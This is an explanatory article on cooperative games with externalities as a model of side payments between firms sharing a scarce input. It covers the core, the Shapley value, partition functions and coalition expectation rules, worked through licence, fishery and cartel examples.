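# Cooperative games with externalities as a model of side payments between firms that share a scarce resource

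## Firms sharing a scarce input, and games with transferable utility

A cooperative game with externalities is a model of players who can form groups and sign binding agreements, where the profit a group can earn depends partly on how the other players are grouped. Economists apply such games to firms that share a limited input, such as a fishing ground, a river, a ration of emission permits, or the capped output of a single supplier. The model specifies how much each group of firms could earn and includes rules for dividing the earnings. Most of its vocabulary comes from an older, simpler kind of game in which outsiders don't affect a group's profit.

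Firms that share an input have a reason to deal with one another whenever some of them use it more profitably than others. Suppose two boats each hold the right to land 10 tonnes of fish, and one makes a profit of 5 per tonne while the other makes 2. Fishing separately, they earn 50 and 20. If the more profitable boat lands all 20 tonnes, the total rises from 70 to 100, but the other owner gives up 20 and will agree only if paid. Any payment between 20 and 50 leaves both owners better off. Economists call money paid between firms under such an agreement a side payment.

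Bardarson (2003), in *Cooperative Harvesting and Core Allocations in Fisheries*, works out a larger case with two nations and two species. Nation 1 makes a profit of 5,000 on each trip for the first species. Nation 2 would lose 4,000 per trip, so it leaves its half of that species' quota uncaught. Nation 1 has boats for only 50 trips, too few to catch even its own half. Working separately, the two nations earn 250,000 and 20,000. When they pool quotas and boats, nation 1 makes 200 trips for the first species, nation 2 works on the second, and joint profit reaches 1,040,000. Bardarson then prices each tonne of quota and each trip of boat capacity at what one more unit would add to the joint profit, and credits each nation with what it brought to the pool. Both end up with 520,000. Since nation 1's fleet earned 1,000,000 of the total, nation 1 has to pay 480,000 to nation 2.

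A much smaller payment would also have been enough, because nation 2 could earn only 20,000 by itself. Cooperative game theory studies which payments would keep everyone cooperating and the reasons for choosing one of them.

### What a group is worth

The players, here firms, form a finite set $N$. A coalition is any non-empty subset of $N$ whose members act together and share the proceeds, and the grand coalition is $N$ itself. The characteristic function $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ a single number, its worth $v(S)$, which is the largest total profit its members can obtain together. The empty set is assigned zero. The pair $(N, v)$ is a transferable-utility game, or TU game. *Coalitional games with transferable utility*, by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, starts from the assumption that any set of players may form a coalition and make a binding agreement that yields a certain profit.

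Let three firms, A, B and C, each own some of an input outright, with these worths:

| Coalition | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 120 | 80 | 40 | 220 | 200 | 140 | 300 |

Separately the firms earn 240, and together they earn 300. No merger along the way loses money either: A and B make 220 jointly against 200 apart, and when C joins them the total goes from 260 to 300. Game theorists call this property superadditivity. For any two coalitions $S$ and $T$ with no member in common,

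$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T).$$

Superadditivity can fail when merging is costly, even though a merged group could always go on doing what its parts did before. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, warned that superadditivity "is not a foregone conclusion" when forming a coalition takes real institutional work. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest version, a fixed communication cost for every coalition of two or more. If that cost is 30 in the example, A and B together earn 190, less than the 200 they earn apart. The three together still earn 270, which is more than 240, so the full merger is profitable even though two of the three possible pairs are not.

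Superadditivity matters because most of the theory assumes that the grand coalition forms and covers only how to split its worth. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, points out that without superadditivity a different arrangement of firms might earn more in total, in which case $v(N)$ would be the wrong amount to divide.

### What one number per group takes for granted

Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, stated that assigning a single figure to a whole group requires the players to measure their utility on the same scale and be able to transfer it freely within the coalition. In practice, they need a common medium, which *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) describes as a divisible, tradeable commodity, typically money, that all players value linearly.

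Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, split the condition in two. One half is a rule of the game: the players may pay one another. The other half concerns their preferences. If $x$ is the outcome (who uses how much of the input, say) and $\xi$ is the money a player receives or pays, the player's utility must have the form

$$U_i(x, \xi) = u_i(x) + \xi.$$

An extra unit of money then adds the same amount to a player's utility whatever the outcome and however rich the player already is. The total available to a coalition depends only on $x$, so its members can first choose the $x$ that maximizes the total and then bargain over the split without reducing the total. Players transfer money rather than utility, and the form above does not require comparing one player's satisfaction with another's.

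Transferable utility is a fair approximation for firms that maximise profit, and a better one than for households. Kaneko and Wooders justify treating utility as linear in money by supposing that the payments are small relative to the players' incomes, which is not true for a small firm that must make a payment larger than its yearly turnover. When profits depend on uncertain catches or river flows, linearity also requires that firms be indifferent between a gamble and its average. Sometimes the rules also forbid payments. Kaneko and Wooders give the example of a vote among three people in which one option is worth 10 each to two of them and the other is worth 15 to the third. Without payments, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). With payments, the voters can reach (5, 5, 10) or any other split of 20.

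Agreements must also be binding. A boat owner who takes money to stay in port and then goes fishing breaks the agreement on which the coalition's worth is based. The model implicitly assumes that courts and contracts enforce such agreements.

### The core

A division of the grand coalition's worth is a list of payoffs, $x_i$ for each firm $i$. The core is the set of divisions that leave no coalition a reason to walk out:

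$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

The equation requires the firms to share out exactly what they earn, and the inequalities require that every group get at least what it could make by leaving. Serrano traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881, and its modern form to Donald Gillies in the 1950s.

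In the three-firm example, A must receive at least 120, B at least 80 and C at least 40. Since A and B must receive at least 220 between them, C can get no more than 80. By the same reasoning, B can get no more than 100 and A no more than 160. Any division of 300 within these limits is in the core. An equal split of 100 each is not in the core, because A can make 120 alone. Giving 150 to A, 110 to B and 40 to C also fails. Each firm gets at least what it earns alone, but A and C together get 190 when they could leave and make 200.

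Many divisions are in the core. For example, the firms could split the gain of 60 equally, which gives them 140, 100 and 60, or share the 300 in proportion to what they earn alone, which gives them 150, 100 and 50. The core contains the deals that would hold up, and it often leaves the firms a lot of room to bargain over which one to choose.

The core can also be empty. Bando and colleagues recall that in a superadditive game with three players, the core is non-empty exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to at most twice the worth of the grand coalition. Here they add up to 560, which is below the limit of 600. The reason for this test is easier to see if every firm is imagined to spend half its time in each of its two possible pairs. The three pairs would then earn half of 560, or 280, which is less than the 300 the grand coalition earns. The theorem of Olga Bondareva and Shapley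 extends this reasoning to any number of players: a TU game has a non-empty core if and only if no such time-sharing scheme among smaller coalitions earns more than the grand coalition does.

If the worth of every pair rises by 20, to 240, 220 and 160, and nothing else changes, the game is still superadditive and the three firms still earn most by staying together. But the time-sharing scheme now yields 310, so however the firms divide their 300, some pair can do better by leaving. A full merger can therefore be the most profitable arrangement even when no division of its profit is stable.

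### The Shapley value

Shapley took another route and looked for one fair division instead of a set of stable ones. Let the firms join the coalition one at a time, in random order, with every order equally likely, and pay each firm the amount its arrival adds to the worth. The Shapley value is the average of these payments:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

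where the sum runs over all coalitions that contain firm $i$, $|S|$ is the number of firms in $S$ and $n$ is the number of firms in the game. The fraction is the share of orders in which $i$ arrives just after the other members of $S$. With three firms there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| A, C, B | 120 | 100 | 80 |
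| B, A, C | 140 | 80 | 80 |
| B, C, A | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Average | 143.3 | 93.3 | 63.3 |

If the plan that earns 300 has firm A using all the input while B and C are idle, A collects the 300, pays B 93.3 and C 63.3, and keeps the rest.

Shapley justified averaging over orders by showing that no other rule meets four conditions, which Serrano lists. The payments must add up to the worth of the grand coalition. Two firms that contribute the same to every coalition must get the same payment. A firm that contributes nothing to any coalition must get nothing. When two games are added together, their payments must add too. Serrano concedes that the last condition is the weakest as a principle of fairness and is mostly a mathematical convenience. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the same rule follows if one drops that condition and the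 one about firms that contribute nothing, and instead requires that a firm's payment depend only on its own contributions.

In the example, the Shapley value lies in the core. A and B together get 236.7 and could make 220 on their own, A and C get 206.7 against 200, and B and C get 156.7 against 140. This follows from the game being convex, which means that a firm never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. A, for example, adds 120 by itself, 140 to B, and 160 to B and C together. Shapley proved in 1971 that in a convex game every row of a table like the one above is a core division. The Shapley value is the average of these rows, and an average of core divisions is also in the core, as *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) explains. The same paper warns that if firms join one by one and collect their contributions as they go, entry is voluntary throughout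 only when merging brings no gain, even though the final division is stable.

Outside convex games, the Shapley value can lie outside the core. If each pair is worth 20 more, the Shapley value is still 143.3, 93.3 and 63.3, because the change treats all three firms alike, but every pair could now earn more by leaving. Shapley's glove example is closer to the case of a scarce input. One player owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. In the only core allocation, the owner of the left glove takes the whole dollar, because competition between the other two drives their shares to zero. The Shapley value gives the left glove's owner two thirds of the dollar and the others a sixth each. The holder of the scarce input does well under both, but the Shapley value also gives something to those whose input is plentiful.

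### When the other firms matter

Every worth so far has been a fixed number that does not depend on what the remaining firms do. Shapley likewise defines a coalition's worth as what it can surely win "regardless of the other players' actions". Serrano also states this assumption explicitly and leaves more general models aside.

A characteristic function adequately describes some situations, which Shubik calls "c-games". His example is a market in which people swap goods they already own. A group can trade among its members, and the worst that outsiders can do to it is refuse to trade. Bardarson's fishery also qualifies, because each nation owns its quota and because he assumes that one fleet's catch does not make fish harder for another to find, which is reasonable for species that swim in large schools. FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, gives a real example in the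 scallops of Georges Bank in the 1980s. Canada and the United States shared them, and neither side's returns depended much on how hard the other fished. But FAO treats these scallops as an exception and contrasts them with the many shared stocks where one country's harvest does reduce another's.

A cap on the input causes a similar problem. Gutiérrez, Llorca and colleagues (2016), in *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms*, study firms that must buy carbon, water or fish quotas from an outside agent with a limited amount to sell. When there is enough for every firm, each group still has a single worth. When there is not, firm A's worth may depend on whether B and C cooperate, because they may request a different amount as partners than as rivals, which changes how much A can buy.

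A coalition's worth can still be a single number if we assume the worst about the outsiders. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, set it at the most the coalition can secure when all the outsiders combine to hold it down. Shapley saw that this figure is too pessimistic if the outsiders would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat. In a two-player example of Shubik's, one player can hold the other to zero only by losing 1,000, while the other can hold the first to zero and collect 10. The characteristic function ignores this difference and gives each of them zero alone.

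When some boats quit a fishing agreement, the others will probably fish for profit rather than ruin themselves to punish those that left. How much they fish depends on whether they still act as one fleet or have split into several. The worth of the boats that left therefore depends on how the others are grouped, and we need a partition function to record it for each possible grouping.

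## The partition function: when a group's worth depends on how the others are grouped

A coalition structure, or partition, assigns every firm to exactly one coalition. Three firms have five possible structures: all apart, all together, and three in which two firms form a pair and the other stays alone. An embedded coalition is a pair $(S, P)$, where $P$ is a coalition structure and $S$ is one of the coalitions in it. With firms A, B and C, the coalition containing only A therefore has two embedded coalitions, one in which B and C are apart and one in which they are partners. The partition function $V$ assigns each embedded coalition a worth $V(S, P)$, the total profit that the members of $S$ obtain when the firms are grouped as in $P$.

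Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, proposed the partition function to generalise von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. They kept side payments and gave results for all games with up to three players. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, call such a game a "TUX game", short for "TU game with externalities".

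The ordinary TU game is a special case. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, say that a game has no externalities if

$$V(S, P) = V(S, P') \quad \text{for every coalition } S \text{ and all structures } P, P' \text{ that contain } S.$$

The structure then adds no information, and we can drop it and write $v(S)$ as before.

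When several coalitions can exist at once, the model also needs a rule for who can pay whom. In Chander (2015), *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, members of a coalition can pay one another, but money does not pass between coalitions. A firm that wants to pay another firm to change its behaviour must first join a coalition with it.

### Sixty licences for three firms

A small example shows where the extra numbers come from. A supplier hands out 60 licences, and a firm needs one for each unit it makes. Firms A, B and C can make 30 units each, so together they could use 90 licences. After all costs, A earns 6 per unit, B earns 4 and C earns 2.

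The supplier treats each coalition as one applicant. It divides the licences equally among the applicants, except that no applicant gets more than it asks for, and any it does not want go to the others. Every coalition asks for as many licences as its members could use. Members can transfer licences among themselves, but a coalition cannot sell them to outsiders.

| Coalition structure | Licences | Worth of each coalition | Total |
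|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C apart | 20 each | A 120, B 80, C 40 | 240 |
| A and B together, C alone | 30 and 30 | A and B 180, C 60 | 240 |
| A and C together, B alone | 30 and 30 | A and C 180, B 120 | 300 |
| B and C together, A alone | 30 and 30 | B and C 120, A 180 | 300 |
| All together | 60 | 300 | 300 |

With three applicants, each gets 20 licences and earns its own margin on each one. If two firms apply as a pair, there are only two applicants, and each applicant gets 30. The pair can use all 30 to run its higher-margin firm at full capacity, so A and B together earn 30 × 6 = 180, and B and C earn 30 × 4 = 120. The firm outside the pair also gets 30 licences, 10 more than before, though it has done nothing.

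Merging has two effects on a pair. The partners can move licences to whichever of them earns more per unit, which is a gain. But they held 40 licences as two applicants and hold only 30 as one, which is a loss. How the two effects compare depends on the margins:

| Pair | Earnings apart | Gain from moving 10 licences to the better firm | Loss of 10 licences | Earnings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
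| A and B | 200 | 20 | 40 | 180 |
| A and C | 160 | 40 | 20 | 180 |
| B and C | 120 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

A and B lose by merging because their margins are close and both fairly high. Moving 10 licences from B to A gains only 2 per licence, while each lost licence would have earned B 4. The margins of A and C are further apart, so they gain 20 in total by merging. B and C break even.

These figures limit the side payments within each pair. C earns 40 when all are apart, and A earns 120, so if the two merge, A can pay C anything from 40 to 60 for the use of its place in the queue. B and C can agree only on a payment of exactly 40 from B, which leaves both with the same profit as before. No payment can make a merger of A and B worthwhile for both. A's profit rises by 60 when B and C merge, and A pays nothing for it. A would have reason to pay them to merge, but it can't do so as an outsider, and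 if it joined them there would be one applicant and a different structure.

When all three merge, they apply as one firm and get all 60 licences. They earn the most by making 30 units at A for 180 and 30 at B for 120. C makes nothing, since each unit it made would take a licence from A or B and earn 2 instead of 6 or 4. C still has to be paid, presumably at least the 40 it could make when all three are apart, which would leave up to 260 for A and B, who made 200 apart. No structure earns more than 300, but two of the pairings also reach 300, because in both of them C makes nothing and A and B each make 30 units. The firms can therefore stop production at C and reach the highest total without a full merger.

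### The same scarcity under another rule

If the supplier instead divides the licences in proportion to demand and nothing else changes, every applicant gets two thirds of what it asks for, because the firms ask for 90 licences in total and there are 60. A single firm gets 20, and a pair gets 40 whether or not the third firm applies independently. Each firm in effect brings 20 licences to any coalition it joins.

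A and B together then make 30 units at 6 and 10 units at 4, which comes to 220. A and C together earn 200, and B and C earn 140. Alone, the firms earn 120, 80 and 40, and all three together earn 300. These are the same seven worths as in the first section's game, where each firm owned some of the input. Each firm working alone earns the same amount whatever the other two do, so there is no longer an externality and a characteristic function is enough.

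The externality comes from the supplier's rule, under which each applicant's share depends on the number of applicants. Scarcity alone does not produce it, since both versions have 60 licences and 90 units of capacity. Proportional division avoids the externality because a pair's demand is the sum of its members' demands. But C's share would still rise if A and B closed one plant on merging and asked for only 30 licences.

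Scarcity still matters in the example. If there were 90 licences, every firm could run at full capacity under either rule, A would always earn 180, B 120 and C 60, and no firm would care how the others were grouped. So the equal-division rule affects profits only because the licences run short. (For a capped input in general, the worths depend on the supplier's rationing rule, and in an open-access resource they depend on how hard the separate groups compete.)

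### How many numbers the model needs

For three firms, a characteristic function has seven entries and a partition function has ten. The three extra entries arise because each firm on its own can face either two separate rivals or one merged rival. A pair needs only one entry because it faces a single outsider.

A structure with $k$ coalitions contains $k$ embedded coalitions, so the total is the sum of $k$ over all structures. Four firms can form one coalition in one way, two in seven ways, three in six ways, and four in one way. A partition function for four firms therefore has $1 + 14 + 18 + 4 = 37$ values, whereas a characteristic function has 15.

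The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these totals under *Number of embedded coalitions in an n-person game* and gives the formula

$$\text{number of embedded coalitions} = B_{n+1} - B_n,$$

where $B_n$, the Bell number, counts the ways to divide $n$ firms into coalitions. The formula has a simple explanation. To single out one coalition in a structure, imagine adding an extra, fictitious firm to it as a marker. Every embedded coalition then corresponds to a division of $n+1$ firms in which the marker is not alone. There are $B_{n+1}$ divisions altogether, and in $B_n$ of them the marker is by itself.

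| Firms | Numbers in a characteristic function | Numbers in a partition function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 37 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 562,595 |

(Some publications give totals one higher. Grabisch (2010), in *The lattice of embedded subsets*, counts 11 for three players and 38 for four because he adds an artificial bottom element, which can stand for the empty coalition.)

With ten firms, a firm on its own has 21,147 worths, one for each way the other nine can be grouped. That is too many to estimate separately, so in applications they come from a rule or a formula. The three-firm table, for example, follows from one sentence about the supplier and a few figures for capacity and margins. If the ten firms were identical, a coalition's worth would depend only on its own size and the sizes of the other coalitions, and 97 numbers would cover every case.

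Grabisch also orders embedded coalitions, and his diagram for three players helps show what a merger can do. One embedded coalition lies above another if its coalition contains the other's and its grouping of all the firms is at least as coarse. Each step upward therefore merges two coalitions. When all the firms are apart, C earns 40 under equal division. From there, C can merge with A to form a pair that earns 180, C can merge with B to form a pair that earns 120, or A and B can merge, leaving C alone with 60. Only the last merger involves an externality, because it changes C's worth without changing C's coalition.

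### Positive and negative externalities

The externality in that step is positive, since the merger of A and B raises C's worth. For a whole game the usual definition requires the same sign everywhere. Take three coalitions $S$, $T$ and $U$ with no members in common, and let $Q$ be any division of the remaining firms, if there are any. The game has positive externalities if in every such case

$$V(S, \{S,\, T \cup U\} \cup Q) > V(S, \{S,\, T,\, U\} \cup Q),$$

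and negative externalities if the inequality always runs the other way. On the left $T$ and $U$ have merged, on the right they are separate, and everything else is the same. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, state the condition in this form and take it from Hafalir (2007), *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*. Chander traces the classification of games by sign to Yi, who published on it in 1997, as well as to Maskin and Hafalir.

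Definitions of positive externalities differ slightly. Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012), in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules*, consider only structures in which one coalition grows by one firm at a time while all the other firms stay single. They require that each enlargement leave no outsider worse off and at least one better off. A stricter definition requires every outsider to gain. With three firms the two definitions are equivalent, because a merger of two leaves only one outsider. With four or more, a game can satisfy the looser definition and fail the stricter one, for instance if a merger helps one outsider and leaves another's payoff unchanged.

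The licence example with equal division has positive externalities under either version. When the other two firms merge, A gains 60, B gains 40 and C gains 20. The externalities would be negative if the supplier served the largest applicant first and divided licences equally only among applicants of the same size, because every merger would then hurt the firm outside it. The firms would still get 20 licences each when apart, but A and B together would take all 60, earn 300 and leave C with nothing, instead of the 40 it earns when the firms are apart.

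Eyckmans and colleagues list cartels and the provision of public goods as examples of positive externalities. When the firms in a cartel cut output together, the price rises for all sellers. Their examples of negative externalities include trade agreements with tariffs on outsiders' goods, and research partnerships that give members an advantage over firms that were left out. A game belongs to neither class if some mergers help outsiders and others harm them.

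Casajus and colleagues work out a cartel example with a formula. Four firms with the same unit cost sell the same good, and the price falls as total output rises. Each cartel chooses its output to maximise its own profit, given what the others produce. If the price at zero output exceeds unit cost by 60, then with $k$ cartels each of them produces $60/(k+1)$ units and earns the same amount per unit, so its profit is

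$$\left(\frac{60}{k+1}\right)^2.$$

With all four firms apart, each earns 144. If two merge, there are three cartels, and each earns 225. The merged pair earned 288 before, so it loses 63, while each of the two outsiders gains 81. The pair cuts its combined output from 24 units to 15, and each outsider responds by raising its output from 12 units to 15, which offsets some of the benefit of the higher price. As in the licence example, a merged pair counts as a single competitor, and the outsiders pick up part of what it gives up. The four firms do gain if they all merge, earning 900 together instead of 576.

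### Mergers that lose money

In both examples two firms can lose by merging, so superadditivity fails even though merging itself costs nothing. Eyckmans and colleagues explain that a merged group can count on its old profit only if the firms outside it do not change their behaviour. In the cartel example the outsiders raise their output. In the licence example the supplier reacts, so A and B no longer receive 40 licences and cannot go on as before.

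The grand coalition does not have this problem, because no outsiders are left to react. Eyckmans and colleagues call a game cohesive when the grand coalition earns at least as much as the firms earn in total under any other structure, and they consider this property almost natural in games with externalities. The licence example is cohesive, though two other structures earn the same total as the grand coalition.

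With externalities, superadditivity does not guarantee cohesiveness. Hafalir proved this for a natural extension of superadditivity, which requires that two coalitions never lose by merging, whatever the others are doing. In a made-up example, three identical firms earn 10 each when apart. If any two merge, they earn 21 together and the third earns nothing. All three together earn 25. The first merger gains the pair 1, and taking in the third firm adds another 4, so every merger is profitable for those who take part. Yet the total falls from 30 to 25, because the first merger costs the outsider 10. The example also assumes some cost of running three firms as one, since otherwise the grand coalition could keep three separate businesses and earn 30.

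Eyckmans and colleagues note that with positive externalities, superadditivity is enough to ensure that total profit does not fall as a coalition grows, because neither the merging firms nor the others lose. Even so, a firm may prefer to stay out if it gains enough from the others' agreement.

### Neighbouring models

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze published a theory in 1974 that also uses coalition structures and is easy to mistake for this one. They start from an ordinary characteristic function and take the structure as given, so each coalition shares its own worth instead of all the firms sharing the worth of the grand coalition. In the game of the first section, if A and B form a pair and C is alone, A and B divide 220 and C keeps 40. If the pair breaks up, A has 120 and B has 80, but C still has 40. The structure determines who shares with whom, but not how much a coalition earns.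 In the licence game with equal division, by contrast, C's worth rises from 40 to 60 when A and B merge, which no characteristic function can express.

Other models keep the externalities but drop the side payments. In Lucas and Maceli (1977), *Discrete Partition Function Games*, each coalition structure gives every player a fixed payoff that cannot be transferred, so players can only try to bring about a structure they like. Lucas and Maceli describe all the stable outcomes for three players. They find one pattern of preferences, in which three structures beat one another in a circle, that leaves the game without a stable set (a group of outcomes that do not beat one another and together beat all the rest). They put the chance of this below one percent if the payoffs are random, but expect it to be more common in real applications. Players may also simply rank the possible structures, with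 no money payoffs. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) contains a three-player example where, whichever pair forms, the player left out and one of the partners prefer to form a pair of their own.

In the licence example, each firm has 20 licences when all three are separate. If two merge, they have 30 between them, so at least one must use fewer than 20 and earn less than before. If all three merge, they have 60, so one firm can use more than 20 only if another uses fewer. A full merger could earn 60 more than the firms make apart, but unless the firms can pay one another, no merger benefits all its members. C in particular would have to stop production without compensation.

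In a purely non-cooperative game, firms cannot sign binding agreements. Each firm chooses its own action, and the usual prediction is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by deviating alone. The partition function combines this approach with the cooperative one. Agreements bind the members of a coalition, but separate coalitions need not have any agreement with each other. In the cartel example, the worths come from an equilibrium in which each cartel acts as a single player.

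The negotiations themselves can also be modeled as a non-cooperative game. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, suppose that firms can write binding agreements and model how they reach them as a bargaining game played move by move. They take as given a partition function that specifies what each coalition will earn under each structure, and the bargaining determines which structure forms. They prove that this game has an equilibrium.

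## What a departing group expects of the others, and the core

The core requires that every coalition get at least what it could earn by leaving. In the licence example, the result of this test for firm A depends on what B and C would do if A left. A would earn 120 if they applied separately and 180 if they applied as a pair. An offer of 150 is therefore enough to keep A if it expects B and C to split up, but not if it expects them to stay together.

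So we first have to settle what A believes about B and C. An expectation rule does this by naming, for each coalition $S$ that might leave, one coalition structure $\psi(S)$ that contains $S$. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, write the worth of leaving as

$$v^{\psi}(S) = V(S, \psi(S)).$$

Each coalition now has a single worth, so we have an ordinary TU game again, with its own core. Each rule for what the departing group expects turns the same partition function into a different TU game, so a game with externalities has a core for each rule.

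With three firms, the rule matters only when one firm leaves by itself, since a departing pair faces a single outsider. In the licence example, A and B can therefore count on 180, A and C on 180, and B and C on 120, whatever they believe. Out of a total of 300, this caps A's share at 180 and B's and C's at 120 each. The minimum each firm must get to stay still depends on the rule.

### Outsiders who do their worst

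Around 1960 Robert Aumann developed two versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's worst case, known as alpha and beta. Under alpha, the group commits to a plan first and the outsiders choose the most damaging reply, so the group's worth is what it can guarantee itself. Under beta, the outsiders commit first and the group makes its best reply, so its worth is what the outsiders cannot stop it from getting. The beta worth is never less than the alpha worth.

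The advantage of alpha is that if a group gains by leaving under this assumption, it gains whatever the others do. Alpha also works reasonably well in the licence example. With three firms, the equal-division rule guarantees each firm at least a third of the licences if it wants them, even if the others ask for more than they can use. A can therefore be sure of 120, B of 80 and C of 40.

Shapley's objection, that the threat may hurt the outsiders too, is serious in the cartel example of the previous section. The price at zero output exceeds unit cost by 60, so the firms left behind can make 60 units, drive the price down to cost and leave the departing group with nothing. Every coalition of fewer than four firms then has a worth of zero, and any division of the monopoly profit of 900 is in the core, even one that gives a single firm everything. But if one firm left, the other three could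 earn 400 as a cartel, and they would have to give that up to carry out the threat. Zhao's result that the alpha and beta cores of oligopolies are non-empty, cited in *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2012), is therefore weak evidence that a cartel would hold together.

### Outsiders who scatter

Under the singleton expectation (gamma in the literature), a departing group expects the remaining firms to stop cooperating and each to do what is best for itself, without trying to harm the group. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1997) uses this expectation to define a core for countries that pollute one another, with treaties that fix emissions and payments.

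In the licence example, A must now get at least 120, B at least 80 and C at least 40. Together with the caps, these minimums leave a wide core, which includes the division (150, 90, 60). In this division, A and B make 30 units each, earn 180 and 120, and each pay C 30 to stay idle. Every pair then gets more than it could make on its own. A and B get 240 rather than 180, A and C get 210 rather than 180, and B and C get 150 rather than 120.

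Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, argue that the other countries would scatter because staying together would mean tolerating a free rider. They may as well put up with this if the country that left is small, but a large country's exit harms them so much that they do better to threaten to break up. The break-up would return the leaver to the no-agreement outcome, which is worse for it than the treaty.

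But the threat may be costly to carry out. Suppose B rejects its 90 and leaves. A and C can make 180 as a pair but only 160 apart, so splitting up would cost them 20. If they stay together, B earns 120 instead of 90.

Chander replies that the firms look further ahead than this. In *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (2003), he lets coalitions merge and break apart freely and assumes that they care only about the final payoffs. He later turned this idea into a definition, the strong core, which B's exit illustrates. A and C had 210 between them under the agreement and now have 180, so at least one of them is worse off. That firm ends the partnership. The three firms, now on their own, earn 120, 80 and 40. They all gain by returning to (150, 90, 60), which gives B the same 90 it started with.

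This works only if the firm that breaks up the pair trusts the others to return to the same deal. If talks stall, A gets 120 and C gets 40 instead of their shares of 180. Chander models the renewed talks as a repeated game in which the players announce whether they will join a coalition, and start again whenever everybody ends up alone. He shows that each division in the strong core is supported by an equilibrium of this game. Firms that can renegotiate quickly might behave like this, but firms that must wait years for the next licence round probably wouldn't.

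With three players the strong core and the core under singleton expectations are always the same, but with five they can differ. In one of Chander's examples, five identical players earn 13 together, and a group that faces only single outsiders earns 2.4 per member. An equal split of 2.6 each is therefore in the core under singleton expectations. But if the players form two pairs and leave one player out, each pair earns 6, or 3 per member. Compared with any division in that core, both pairs would gain from this arrangement, so neither has a reason to break up, and the strong core is empty. Singleton expectations exclude this arrangement because they assume that everyone outside a departing group stays single.

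### Outsiders who stay together

Under the merged-outsiders expectation (delta), the firms left behind stay together as one coalition. One firm's exit does not cancel the contracts among the rest, and in the licence example A and C do better by keeping theirs after B leaves.

Both expectations go back to Hart and Kurz's *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983). Chander points out that Hart and Kurz considered only one member leaving one coalition, and that the definitions now in use differ slightly from theirs. A contract can also determine which expectation to use. If the agreement lapses as soon as any member leaves, the singleton expectation is right, at least until the others sign a new agreement. If it stays in force for the remaining members, the merged-outsiders expectation is the better guess.

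If the other two firms merge when one leaves, A must get at least 180 to stay, B 120 and C 60. That adds up to 360, but there is only 300 to share, so the core is empty. Each firm wants to stay outside while the other two cooperate, but only one can.

C's demand in particular looks mistaken. If C leaves, A and B will split up, because they earn 200 apart and only 180 as a pair, and C will then earn 40. Chander and Tulkens object more generally that the belief rewards free riding, because it credits every leaver with the full benefit of an agreement among the others, even though the leaver's exit has made that agreement less valuable.

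### Firms that are not sure

A firm may simply not know what the others will do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let a departing coalition attach a probability $h(P)$ to each structure $P$ it could end up in, and define its worth as the average

$$V^{h}(S) = \sum_{P \ni S} h(P)\, V(S, P).$$

This reduces to the singleton expectation if all the probability is on each outsider acting alone, and to the merged-outsiders expectation if it is all on the outsiders forming a single coalition.

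Suppose each licence firm believes that the other two will stay together with probability $p$. A then needs $120 + 60p$, B needs $80 + 40p$ and C needs $40 + 20p$. The sum is $240 + 120p$, which is at most 300 only if $p \le 1/2$. At exactly one half, the core has shrunk to a single division, (150, 100, 50), and above that it is empty. If the firms hold different beliefs $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, the condition becomes

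$$3p_A + 2p_B + p_C \le 3.$$

A's optimism shrinks the core the most because A gains the most when the other two firms merge. If only A is certain that the other two will stay together, the core contains only (180, 80, 40). The core is also nonempty if only B and C are each certain that the other two will stay together, but it is empty if A and either B or C are.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove a similar result for symmetric games, in which a coalition's worth depends only on the sizes of the coalitions. With positive externalities and three players, the core is non-empty if a player who leaves alone thinks the other two are unlikely enough to merge. To extend this to more players, they require beliefs to shift towards scattered outsiders as the number of players grows. They justify this condition by arguing that large numbers of outsiders find it harder to coordinate. With negative externalities,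 beliefs must instead shift towards merged outsiders, so this justification no longer applies.

Their 2012 paper makes the beliefs more specific. Firms with the same unit cost compete in quantities, and a departing group assigns a higher probability to structures in which the outsiders earn more in total. With five firms, a lone leaver assigns a probability of about 47 percent to the other four forming two groups, 40 percent to three groups, and 7 percent each to one merged group and to complete break-up. With linear demand, the core is empty for 3 to 11 firms because a single firm expects to earn more outside than an equal share of the monopoly profit. The core is non-empty for 12 or more firms because a lone leaver expects more competitors in a larger industry, while the monopoly profit does not depend on the number of firms.

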